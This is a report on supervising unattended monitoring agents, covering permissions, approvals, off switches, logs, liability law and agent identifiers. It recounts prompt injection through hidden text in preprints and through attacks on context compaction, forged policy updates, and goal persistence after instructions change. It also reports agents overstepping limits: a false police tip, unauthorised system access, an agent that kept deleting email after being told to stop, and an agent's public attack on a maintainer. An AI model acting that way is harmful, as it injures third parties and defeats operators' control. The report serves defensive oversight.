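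In 2025, several arXiv preprints turned out to contain hidden instructions, in white or very small type, asking AI reviewers for a favourable assessment. Each instruction was meant to influence a single review, but a monitoring agent that obeyed one could do more lasting harm, because it might save the favourable verdict and use it to judge later papers.

Outside text can also affect which rules survive compaction. Chen placed material in the transcript designed to make the summarising model omit a rule. The simplest version caused no more violations than ordinary compaction, but the most effective version for each of three models raised the violation rate to between 65% and 100%. Labelling outside text as untrusted didn't help in a related test, because a label can't restore a rule that compaction has already removed. Pinning kept violations at 0% against the simpler versions.

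For the preprint agent, the harness could give the model only the text that a human reader would see on the page. It could also accept new rules only from the group leader. These measures would stop a paper from changing the agent's instructions, but a paper could still mislead the agent about the science. That is another reason to give every note a source and to reread the paper before relying on the note.

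### When the model or the operator changes

An agent that keeps following its original instructions can fail its operator when the operator's goals change. Suppose the research group moves from blood cancers to solid tumours and nobody updates the watch condition. The agent still follows its instructions and its measured error rate stays the same, but its emails become less useful every week. If the clinicians stop opening them, the agent might infer the reason, but it can't be certain.

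An agent may keep pursuing its old goal after its instructions change. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then instructed them to minimise emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch, while Sonnet with reasoning usually switched.

In another test, models took over a portfolio after the goal had changed from low emissions to profit. Most invested new money according to the new goal but didn't sell the old shares. Similarly, the preprint agent could apply a new watch condition to new papers but leave paragraphs in the summary that don't meet it. When the group leader changes the condition, they should also specify what to do with existing notes and text.

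The agent also has to tell whether a change is genuine. When Chen inserted a message that falsely claimed to be the operator's new policy, agents with pinned rules broke them in 17% of cases. Telling the models that nothing in the conversation could override a pinned rule reduced this only to 10%. Real and forged updates both reach the model as text, so it can't reliably tell them apart. The group leader should therefore change the rules through a settings page or a file that the agent can't edit.

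After a model update, the new model may interpret "changes the picture" more broadly or narrowly than the old one did, even though the stored instruction is the same. It also inherits the old model's notes, much as the models in the trading simulation inherited GPT-4o-mini's transcript.

The group can test for this before switching by giving both models the same old papers and comparing their decisions. If the models would disagree on one paper in ten, a set of 12 has a 72% chance of revealing at least one disagreement (1 − 0.9¹²), and a set of 50 has a 99.5% chance. The set should include many borderline papers, since the models will probably agree on the obvious ones.

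### Restating, restarting and separating

Restating the rules at the start of every run takes little effort and has the strongest evidence behind it. Timing matters, because in the inbox experiment a reminder after a bad summary only partly repaired the damage. Restating can't correct a rule that was wrong or is out of date. A short, dated list of the rules that the group leader reviews every few months would reduce that risk.

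A fresh session also discards drifted goals and odd habits. If the run fits comfortably in the context window, as the forty abstracts of an ordinary morning do, it makes compaction unnecessary too. Avoiding compaction is useful. In *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a programming agent that kept its full transcript continued in its original direction in all 15 runs, while two methods that discarded a lot of information did clearly worse. Mittal likewise found that success fell faster with length when models received a shortened history.

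But a wrong note persists through every restart, and keeping more notes may not help. Khanal and colleagues added a memory to all ten of their models, and none scored better on long tasks.

Separating background memory from the user's conversation would close the route that Zhang and colleagues found in OpenClaw, but it would also make the agent less convenient. OpenClaw shares the session so that the agent can pick up from what it found while the user was away. With separate memories, the agent might not know what a clinician means by "that paper from this morning". A reasonable compromise is for the agent to look up background notes when the conversation requires them, with the source attached, rather than loading them all automatically.

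None of these measures removes a mistake already in the notes, so somebody also has to check the notes. At 99% reliability, with every mistake carrying over, an average of 31 of 90 runs were affected. That average would fall to about 13 if the group restored the notes to a sound state every 30 runs, and to about 3.5 if it did so every seven. These lower figures optimistically assume that each check finds every mistake. A weekly check needn't take long if the harness lists only the notes that changed that week. The harness should also keep dated copies, so that when the group finds a bad note from March, it can see which later notes and emails were based on it.

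## Permissions, approvals and logs

A weekly check of the notes may find a mistake only after the agent has acted on it. Suppose the group leader moves the preprint agent's run to 3 a.m. so that the summary is ready by breakfast, and hasn't thought about the agent's rules since March. One night in June, when nobody is awake to object, the agent decides to email a doctor at another hospital. The leader can supervise that decision only by setting limits beforehand, having the agent wait for approval in the morning, or reading a log afterwards.

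### Limits that work at 3 a.m.

The simplest limit is to let the agent read but not change or send anything. A read-only agent can still miss papers and waste money, but it can't email a wrong result to a clinician. Read-only access also works well for a trial period. For the first month, the agent could save the emails it would have sent, and the leader could compare them with the ones that were worth sending.

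Read-only access still needs to be narrow. An agent that can read a mailbox and open any web address can leak the mailbox's contents by putting them into an address it requests. The preprint agent needs access to the preprint servers and the evidence summary, but not to the leader's correspondence. Anthropic lets the operator of a Claude Code routine set how much of the internet a run can reach.

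The harness has to enforce a limit such as "never email anyone outside the group." In a prompt, the rule is only text for the model to interpret, and compaction may remove it. Lambert (2026) objects in *Ensuring proper AI security controls* that such a rule puts the control in the same place as the thing it controls. If ordinary code in the harness refuses every address outside the group, the agent can't send the email, whatever the model outputs.

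Once the agent has to write to people, it should have its own account. The leader can then cut off the agent without losing access to their own email, and a clinician can see that an agent wrote the message. Searching the leader's mailbox is one way authorization drift can start, and the agent is less likely to do that if it has a mailbox that holds only its own correspondence. However, colleagues may pay less attention to messages from an automated address, and someone has to take over the account when the person who set it up leaves.

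Using several agents doesn't by itself separate what each can access. xAI's Grok Bot documentation, *Approvals, security, and privacy*, warns users not to rely on separate Bots for security, because a user's Bots all share one cloud computer, including its files and logged-in browser sessions. Those sessions stay open even after the user deletes a Bot.

Limits on spending and email restrict how much harm a fault can do before anyone notices. If the agent can spend at most $2 a day and the leader checks the bill once a month, a fault can waste about $60. If the agent can send only one email a day, and only to two permitted recipients, a fault during a two-week holiday can produce at most 14 emails, all to people who know about the agent.

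*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an experimental system for long-running agents, which includes such a list. Before the agent sends an email, code compares the recipient with the list, and the system's model-based safety check can't override the result. Fixed rules also block emails that contain passwords or details of the system's internals. These checks would not stop the agent from sending the right clinician a wrong remission time.

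### Approval, expiry and the off switch

A person can catch that kind of error, but approval is worthwhile mainly for actions that nobody can undo. The agent can rewrite a paragraph of the summary without asking if the harness keeps the old version, but it should ask before sending an email, because it can't take that back. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified about a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers and judged 0.8% irreversible. If that share is roughly right, an agent that asks only before irreversible actions would do so about once every 125 actions. The preprint agent would need approval for one email a month.

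The approval request should show the email's exact text, its recipients and the passage in the paper that supports the claim. The harness has to send exactly what the leader approved. If the model rewrites the email, or a new version of the paper appears while the request is waiting, the leader should have to approve the email again.

An agent may ask for approval at 3 a.m., when nobody is awake to answer, so it matters how the product handles unanswered requests. A ChatGPT scheduled task pauses, so it stops monitoring. In Grok Bot, a request from background work expires after 30 minutes and the action doesn't happen. A request made at 3:04 would expire at 3:34, hours before the group's leader woke up. If background work sends an email from the Bot's own address, though, Grok Bot saves it as a draft until the user presses Send. Drafts suit the research group best, since the agent can keep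 reading new papers while an email waits.

An expiry date ends a permission unless the operator renews it. This guards against the operator forgetting the agent, because the permission ends even if nobody notices a problem. The formula for the polling interval, √(2c/(r·w)), also gives the best time between renewals if a renewal always catches out-of-date instructions, where c is the cost of one renewal, r is the rate at which the agent's instructions go out of date, and w is the cost of each day they stay out of date. If a renewal takes $20 of the leader's time, the instructions go out of date once a year (r = 1/365), and each day with the wrong instructions costs $2, the best interval is √7,300, or about 85 days.

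If the agent stopped on day 85, people might not notice, so the harness should remind the leader to renew a week in advance. If the leader doesn't answer, the harness should withdraw the agent's permission to send emails but let it go on reading and saving drafts. The renewal page should list the current instructions, the accounts the agent can use and the emails it has sent since the last renewal. Otherwise the leader will probably click "renew" without looking.

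An off switch also has to work even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Lambert notes that Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent kept deleting her email after she told it to stop. Typing "stop" into a chat only gives the model another message to read, so a working switch has to turn off the timers, end the current run and hold everything in the outbox. The operator may also have to revoke the agent's logins at each outside service, in case a copy is running elsewhere.

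More than one person should be able to use the switch. Anthropic provides a toggle that pauses a routine's schedule, but each routine belongs to one person's account and isn't shared with teammates. If the leader is on a long flight, a clinician who receives ten wrong emails can't pause the routine. The group should give a second person control of the agent's email account and test the switch during a run before anyone needs it.

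### What products do by default

The documentation for three products shows how much these defaults vary. Anthropic's page on routines dates from May 2026, OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) from April, and xAI's page from November. Workspace agents are agents that a team shares inside a company's or university's ChatGPT account.

| | Claude Code routines | ChatGPT workspace agents | Grok Bot |
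|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | None during a run | A person approves actions that change data, unless the builder changes this | An automated check lets most actions run and asks the user about others |
| Whose identity | The user's | In ChatGPT, the current user's where possible; in Slack, generally a shared account or one the builder chose | Its own email address, but the user's saved logins |
| Limits | Runs per day; code changes only on Claude's own branches | Spending across the workspace or by role, with no separate cap for each agent | Built-in safety checks and the user's own rules |
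| Ways to stop it | Pause or delete the routine | Administrators can unpublish or delete the agent | Pause its routines, sign out and revoke access |

None of the three documents describes an expiry date for an agent or its permissions. The group can add one by using an email login that expires on a set date, which many services offer.

OpenAI's workspace agents come closest to the controls described above, because they require approval for changes by default and let builders restrict an action's details, such as an email's recipients if the email app supports it. But Slack can't pause a run while each person logs in, so the agent generally works through a connection set up in advance. A colleague who asks it a question could therefore receive information that only the builder has permission to see.

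A person's first dot acts on that person's behalf, but Reynar reports that OpenAI is testing specialist dots with their own identity and credentials. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users can give dots Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts.

Some approvals last much longer than the user may expect. When a Grok Bot user chooses "Always allow", the Bot saves a rule and can carry out similar actions without asking again, so a permission granted in a hurry in March is still in force in June. The Bot can also use a saved payment card without asking each time, so xAI advises people who want to approve every payment not to save a card. Saved approvals are more limited in ChatGPT, where they can't override a workspace's restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*.

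### How people supervise

The case for frequent approvals is that a person who knows the situation can catch mistakes that no fixed limit anticipates. For example, some emails in HALO revealed more than their recipients should have known, which no rule about recipients or spending would catch. Frequent requests also keep the operator in regular contact with the agent's work, which may help them notice that it has misunderstood them.

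But many prompts make an agent slow and irritating, so people may turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that by default Claude Code asks before every file change and command, so a user can't start a large task and walk away. Some developers skip the permission checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, whose users switch to a mode with no enforced limits. A strict default can therefore leave some people with less protection than a moderate one would. People who leave the prompts on may still stop reading them. The programmer Simon Willison calls this confirmation fatigue and doubts that clicking "OK" every few steps leads to safe behaviour.

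Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, since this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

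This interpretation is plausible, but others also fit the data. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may give Claude harder tasks that need more correction. People who disliked the results may also have left long before their 750th session. Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a dangerous action. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% users interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers can use it with less effort.

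A bigger problem for monitoring agents is that somebody has to be there to interrupt them. The approval and interruption figures come from interactive programming sessions, where most turns take under a minute. A group leader who stops approving the preprint agent's emails before they are sent can't rely on interrupting it instead, because it may send one at 3 a.m. when nobody is watching.

Anthropic's business data include agents that resemble monitoring agents. Claude rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Routine checks of a system's health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and watching email for urgent business messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. These agents worked with little direction, but on tasks where Claude judged a mistake would do little harm. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all tool calls, but that figure is probably too high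 because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

People approve 93% of what agents ask for, according to Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The human in the loop illusion*. Careful readers could also approve this many, because most requests are harmless. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 720 would have required a person's approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused 7. If the reviewer was right every time, a perfectly careful person would have approved 99% of the requests. The important number is how many of the seven a tired person would have caught, which an approval rate doesn't measure.

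Older research on automation suggests that people overseeing an automated system might not catch many of its mistakes. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers carry out two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers were supposed to notice when the system missed a fault. They caught far fewer of its failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. They did well when watching the gauges was their only task, but the leader of a research group always has other tasks.

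People also miss targets more often when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images, a task much like airport baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. These experiments lasted hours rather than months, and reading a draft email is a different task from scanning an image. But there is little reason to expect attention to improve when failures are months or years apart. If the preprint agent asks for approval once a month and 1% of its drafts contain a serious error, the leader will see one about every eight years.

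Reducing the number of prompts therefore helps with fatigue but doesn't solve the problem of rare failures. The group could occasionally give the leader a draft with a deliberately wrong figure, and see whether the leader catches it. The harness would never send this draft. The approval page could also ask the leader to copy the median remission from the paper rather than just click "OK", since a step that would be intolerable forty times a day is reasonable once a month.

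An automated reviewer doesn't get tired and is available at any hour. With Auto-review, Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often than when users approve actions themselves. In the snapshot, the reviewer refused seven of 10,000 actions. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those refusals and stopped after the other three. Automated reviewers also make mistakes. Willison points out that in one evaluation, Anthropic's auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of cases. For the research group, a second model is a sensible check on drafts before the leader sees them. Using it to replace the leader's review would save almost no time, because there is only one email a month.

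### A log for reconstructing a decision

Suppose that in November a clinician asks why the agent emailed them about a trial in March. By then the server may show version 2 of the paper, OpenAI or Anthropic may have replaced the model, and the leader may have rewritten the rules. To reconstruct the decision, the group needs a log of:

- what started the run, such as the timer or a clinician's reply, and when
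- the text of the paper as the model received it, with its version number, because a link may now lead to something different
- the exact version of the model and its settings, because a product can keep its name when the model behind it changes
- everything else the harness loaded, including the watch condition, the permissions, the agent's notes and any summary left by compaction
- the exact action the model requested, the reply from the email service, and who approved it.

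Like the regular status message, the log should come from the harness's own records, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. The log also has to cover mornings when the agent did nothing, because if the clinician asks instead why they never heard about a trial, the answer will be in the record of the run that dismissed it. The abstracts are small enough to store, at about 64 kilobytes a day, or about 23 megabytes a year.

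During normal operation, Springdrift adds new records but never changes old ones. It finds the current state by replaying the records in order. The log records every model call, tool call and safety decision, and links each one to the event that led to it. Each entry includes the model used and the time taken.

Using only the log, Brady reconstructs a decision made on 28 March 2026. The input arrived at 11:05:14 and passed the safety check. The system classified it as complex and sent it to Claude Opus 4.6. Over the next 56 seconds, the agent made six model calls and five tool calls, looking up earlier records and saving what it found. It then gave a short answer.

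The agent operated on 19 of the deployment's 23 days. In that time the log gained 24,035 entries, and all the stored records took up 41.3 megabytes. At that rate, a year of records would take up less than a gigabyte.

A complete log can still mislead if it doesn't show who sent each message. Springdrift's helper agents had a tool for asking the operator questions, but it inserted their text into the main agent's input as if the operator had written it, so the log showed ordinary user messages. The main agent detected that its conversations looked odd and identified the cause, and Brady replaced the tool. A log should therefore record which program or person sent each message. In the research group, this would show whether a line was a rule from the leader or a sentence the agent had copied out of a paper.

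The deployment shows little more than that such a log is feasible. It involved one copy of the system and one operator. Brady chose five episodes to illustrate the agent's ability to diagnose problems and did not systematically check how often its diagnoses were right. The system was also still changing. Its safety checks rejected an action or sent it back for changes in 37% of cases, partly because Brady was adjusting the thresholds. The date of the worked example is also unresolved, since Brady identifies it as the diagnosis of a software bug that the report dates elsewhere to 15 March. Nobody outside the project tested whether they could reconstruct a decision many months later.

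A log also can't fully explain why the model made its choice. With the saved inputs, the group could run the same model again with one note removed and see whether it still sends the email. The group would have to repeat this test several times, since the model may answer differently each time, and the provider must still offer the old model.

Commercial products offer parts of this. OpenAI exports logs of workspace agents for companies and universities in files that nobody can alter, and 99% of events appear within 30 minutes. The logs cover changes to triggers and every time an agent reads or writes its memory. OpenAI lists metadata among the information stored about calls to outside services, but this may not include the text the agent read, so the research group should save its own copy of each abstract.

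### The controls for the preprint agent

The group could set up its agent like this:

| Control | Setting | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only watching | The agent reads the servers and its own mailbox, but not the leader's | It misjudges a paper |
| Separate credentials | It has its own email address, labelled as an agent | Colleagues ignore its emails |
| Spending and recipients | $2 a day, one email a day, two clinicians | A wrong email reaches the right person |
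| Approval | The leader approves each email; changes to the summary need no approval, but the harness keeps old versions | The leader approves without reading |
| Expiry | Permission to email ends after 85 days unless the leader renews it | The rules go out of date the day after a renewal |
| Off switch | The leader and one clinician can stop runs and hold emails | Some emails have already gone out |
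| Log | The harness saves what the model received and did in every run | The model's reason remains uncertain |

If each approval takes five minutes and each renewal takes twenty, twelve approvals and four renewals take the leader two hours and twenty minutes a year. Approving every search and every change to the summary would take far longer, and the leader would probably read each request less carefully.

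## Who answers for what an unattended agent does

With these controls, the group leader reads about one email a month and doesn't review the rest of the preprint agent's work. If an unreviewed paragraph in the evidence summary gives the wrong remission time and a clinician relies on it, somebody has to explain the mistake, correct it and perhaps pay for the harm. The leader wrote the instruction, one company trained the model and another may have built the harness, but none of them chose that paragraph. Two incidents in 2026 raised the same problem and affected real people.

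### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a website where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and asked the police to get in touch, but left no name or contact details (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*).

According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". Nobody at Anthropic picked the police site or asked for a tip, but it is foreseeable that a model filling in forms on random live websites will send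 some to people who take them seriously. Anthropic could have prevented the false tip by having the harness block every submission, or by using saved copies of the pages.

Only Anthropic had the records that connected the tip to its model. It found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip therefore did little harm, though this may have been luck, since officials didn't explain why it had gone to spam.

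Rosenberg (2026) reported in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that police officials met Anthropic's representatives. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for its internal tests and began changing its training. It attributed most of the incidents it disclosed that week to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation doesn't fit the tip well, because in the published accounts no restriction blocked the model. The instructions seem to be at least as much at fault as the model.

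Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". They included visa applications on a US State Department form. According to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026), an Anthropic model submitted one in May and 19 in August, and the company told the department in October. The department processed none of them.

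Anthropic had also been slow to find more serious cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed the fourth, from January, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered that case only after further checks in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage had flagged. A person working full time would need about 77 years to read those at one minute each, so even a complete log is of little use in assigning responsibility without a practical way to search it.

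### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered the project a small change to speed up some code. Shambaugh rejected it because the project had set the task aside for human newcomers and wanted a person to take responsibility for any AI-written contribution. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh described this in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent later posted an apology but kept offering code to other projects.

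At first nobody could tell who was running the agent. About a week later, the operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously, and he published their explanation. The operator described the agent as an experiment in contributing to scientific software. It had timed reminders to check for mentions of itself, look for projects and answer comments, so it was a monitoring agent in this report's sense. When it reported a comment, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. The operator said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. The agent's personality file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down, and the operator wasn't sure where all of those lines had come from.

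This account is hard to check because the operator is still anonymous. Even if it is accurate, the operator knew that the agent was answering strangers without review, and could have stopped it at any time. They left it running for six days after the attack.

Others had less information or less control. GitHub hosted the agent's account and could have suspended it. Its terms make the person who sets up an automated account responsible for what the account does, but that doesn't help a victim who can't find the person. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so none of them could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh did most of the repair himself, by answering the accusations in public and working out what had happened.

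The Philadelphia police had a well-known company to deal with but didn't learn of the tip for 81 days, so better incident reporting would have helped them. A link between the agent and its operator would have helped Shambaugh, who knew about the attack almost at once but had nobody to hold to account.

### Why time blurs responsibility

Someone who gives an agent a standing instruction decides before the agent acts, so they may not know what an email will say, as they would if they wrote and sent it themselves. Suppose the group leader writes the preprint agent's instructions in March. In April the agent saves a mistaken note about a trial, which the leader never sees. In May the model's provider, which has never seen the instructions, replaces the model. In June the new model relies on the note and emails a doctor. If any one of these steps had not happened, the email might not have gone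 out.

Courts deciding whether someone was negligent usually ask what a reasonable person in that position would have foreseen. For a standing instruction, they could ask this about the day the operator wrote it or about each day the operator left it running. The second is fairer, because an operator learns more over time. Nobody could have predicted the exact post about Shambaugh when the agent was set up. But once the post appeared, the operator had good reason to pause the agent, and leaving it running for the next six days is much harder to excuse.

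A mistake can also be repeated during a long delay. An agent that ran daily would have completed another 72 runs in the 72 days before Anthropic found the false tip. People may also leave. Zhu and Cai distinguish an agent's memory from its lasting authority to act. If the group leader moves to another hospital, the agent's notes will still contain the task, but it may no longer be clear whether anybody wants it done or has the right to authorise it.

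The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some actions of learning machines, because neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control them. This is a serious objection to blaming someone for a particular sentence the agent wrote, but a weaker one to making them repair the damage. A dog's owner can't predict each bite, but the law in many places still makes the owner pay, because the owner chose to keep the dog and can put it on a lead.

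### Operator, developer or both

The simplest position is that the operator answers for the agent as they would for any other tool. The operator chooses the task and the permissions, benefits from the work, and can switch the agent off. The rule also prevents people from avoiding responsibility by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

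However, an operator may be unable to discover a fault in the model. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A group leader who approved a reasonable instruction and checked the notes every week could end up in that position. An operator may also be impossible to find or unable to pay.

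The developer is in a different position because it can test the model before release, watch for faults across many customers, and fix a fault for all of them at once. Developers can't plausibly claim to be surprised by overstepping, given how often capable models did it in the tests by Cao and colleagues. The researchers also used a language model to compare the 3,911 actions they had marked as oversteps with legal provisions in the EU, mainland China, Singapore and Hong Kong. It matched 2,525 of them to at least one provision, most often a rule against collecting more data than necessary. These matches make this type of harm foreseeable, although they don't establish that anyone broke the law, and the tasks were designed to tempt the models.

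Holding the developer responsible for everything would also be unfair, because the developer can't foresee what each operator will ask for. A company that had to pay for every misuse would probably restrict its agents heavily or stop offering them to individuals. The developer can also be hard to identify. The agent that attacked Shambaugh combined free software with models from several companies, and its personality file included an instruction not to back down.

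The case for shared duties is that each party can take precautions that the other can't. Suppose each agent of some type causes $100 of harm a year on average. The developer could halve this with a safer default setting that costs $1 per agent. The operator could halve the remaining harm by reviewing the agent's work for $20 a year.

| Who takes precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
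|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Operator only | $20 | $50 | $70 |
| Developer only | $1 | $50 | $51 |
| Both | $21 | $25 | $46 |

If only the operator pays for harm, the developer has little direct reason to spend the extra dollar, though customers who know about the risk could insist on the safer setting. If only the developer pays, the operator has no financial reason to review anything. The total cost is lowest when the law requires a precaution from each of them.

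When responsibility is shared, each party may blame the other while the victim waits. One remedy is to let the victim claim the full amount from either party and have the two divide it between themselves. Zhu and Cai point out that the people an agent affects may never have agreed to its use, and argue that these people need their own ways to hear about a problem, contest it and get it corrected. For the preprint agent, the operator is the obvious first contact, because a clinician who receives a wrong email shouldn't have to work out whether the model, the harness or the instruction was at fault. The group can settle that with its suppliers afterwards.

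### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Three articles on high-risk systems address unattended operation most directly:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
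| 14 | Provider | People can understand, override and stop the system while it is in use |
| 26 | Deployer | Competent people with real authority oversee the system; the deployer monitors it, keeps the logs it controls for at least six months and reports serious incidents |

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. As of December 2026, all three articles are due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

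Many monitoring agents will fall outside them even then. An agent that summarises papers for a research group is probably not high-risk, although software intended to guide the treatment of individual patients could be. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh may well be one of them.

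For covered systems, Article 14 requires oversight that suits the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't settle whether someone must be on duty at 3 a.m. when an agent runs all night. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for work that lasts months. A deployer that kept logs only that long would have deleted the record of a March email by the time a clinician asked about it in November.

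Since August 2026, Article 50 has also required providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This is another reason to label the preprint agent's emails, even though the agent isn't high-risk.

Compensation depends on other laws. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective product won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and courts can presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and some loss of data. It doesn't cover harm to someone's reputation, and it exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business,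 so Shambaugh would probably have had no claim under it. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims still depend on each country's law.

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI agents, so courts apply existing rules on negligence, defective products and defamation, which vary by state. An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because American agency law requires an agent to be a person or an organisation that can bear legal duties. A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else caused it. ABC News reports that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' break-in at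 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July. Courts may soon have to say more about developers' duties as a result.

Singapore has chosen guidance over new legal duties. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to set an agent's limits before deploying it, decide which people are accountable for it, and require human approval at important points. It also covers technical controls and the information users need. The framework suits monitoring agents better than the AI Act in one respect, because it applies to agents whether or not their use is on a high-risk list. But because the framework is voluntary, an operator who wants to remain anonymous can ignore it.

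### Identifiers for agents

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed that running AI systems carry identifiers, which other people could use to look up information about a system or report a problem. One version would work like a car's number plate:

1. The operator registers the agent with an issuer, such as the company that hosts it, and proves who they are.
2. The issuer gives the agent a digital credential that others can check but can't easily forge.
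3. The agent attaches the credential when it submits a form, sends an email or publishes a post.
4. Someone with a complaint sends the identifier to the issuer, which contacts the operator or suspends the agent. It reveals the operator's name only under agreed conditions, such as a court order.

OpenAI's browsing agent signs its requests so that websites can verify where they come from. The signature identifies the company but not the user who set the task. Singapore's framework recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to an accountable person or department. The US standards agency NIST began work on identity and authorisation for agents in early 2026.

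An identifier could have given Shambaugh a way to reach the operator on the first day instead of waiting a week, though it would not have prevented the attack on him. In Philadelphia, the police could have learned in July that the tip came from an Anthropic model if the form had carried a credential.

The main objection to requiring agents to carry identifiers is that the operators who most need to be identified can most easily avoid it. Someone who runs open-source software on their own machine can leave out the credential or let the agent use an ordinary browser. The burden would then fall on careful operators, in a system that misses careless ones. Websites could refuse visitors without a credential, but they would also have to make human visitors prove that they are human. A police tip line can't easily do that, because some witnesses will come forward only if they can remain anonymous.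 Sites whose users have good reasons to write under pseudonyms face the same problem. A register of agents and their operators would also tempt hackers and governments.

These are good reasons not to require an identifier for everything an agent reads or does. The case for requiring one is stronger when an agent's actions reach other people, such as publishing a post or contributing code, on services that already require an account. GitHub could ask operators to register their automated accounts, and could keep the operators' names private unless there is a serious complaint. Some operators would still evade the rule, but GitHub could suspend unregistered agents without first finding out who runs them.

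### Reporting incidents

After Anthropic's disclosures in October, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI companies must notify the people affected by security incidents and fix the problems. Aydogan notes that its statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. California already requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it defines these incidents by dangers such as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

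The false tip probably would not have qualified under either of these laws, because it injured nobody and caused no serious damage. If the spam filter had let it through, detectives might have wasted weeks on it or questioned an innocent person. Excluding such near misses is a weakness in rules based on harm, because reporting them lets others fix a fault before it does damage. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident also does nothing about slow detection. Anthropic didn't notice the tip for 72 days, then took nine more to notify the police, which would have met a 15-day limit. A rule could address this by requiring companies to review unattended actions on outside systems within a fixed period.

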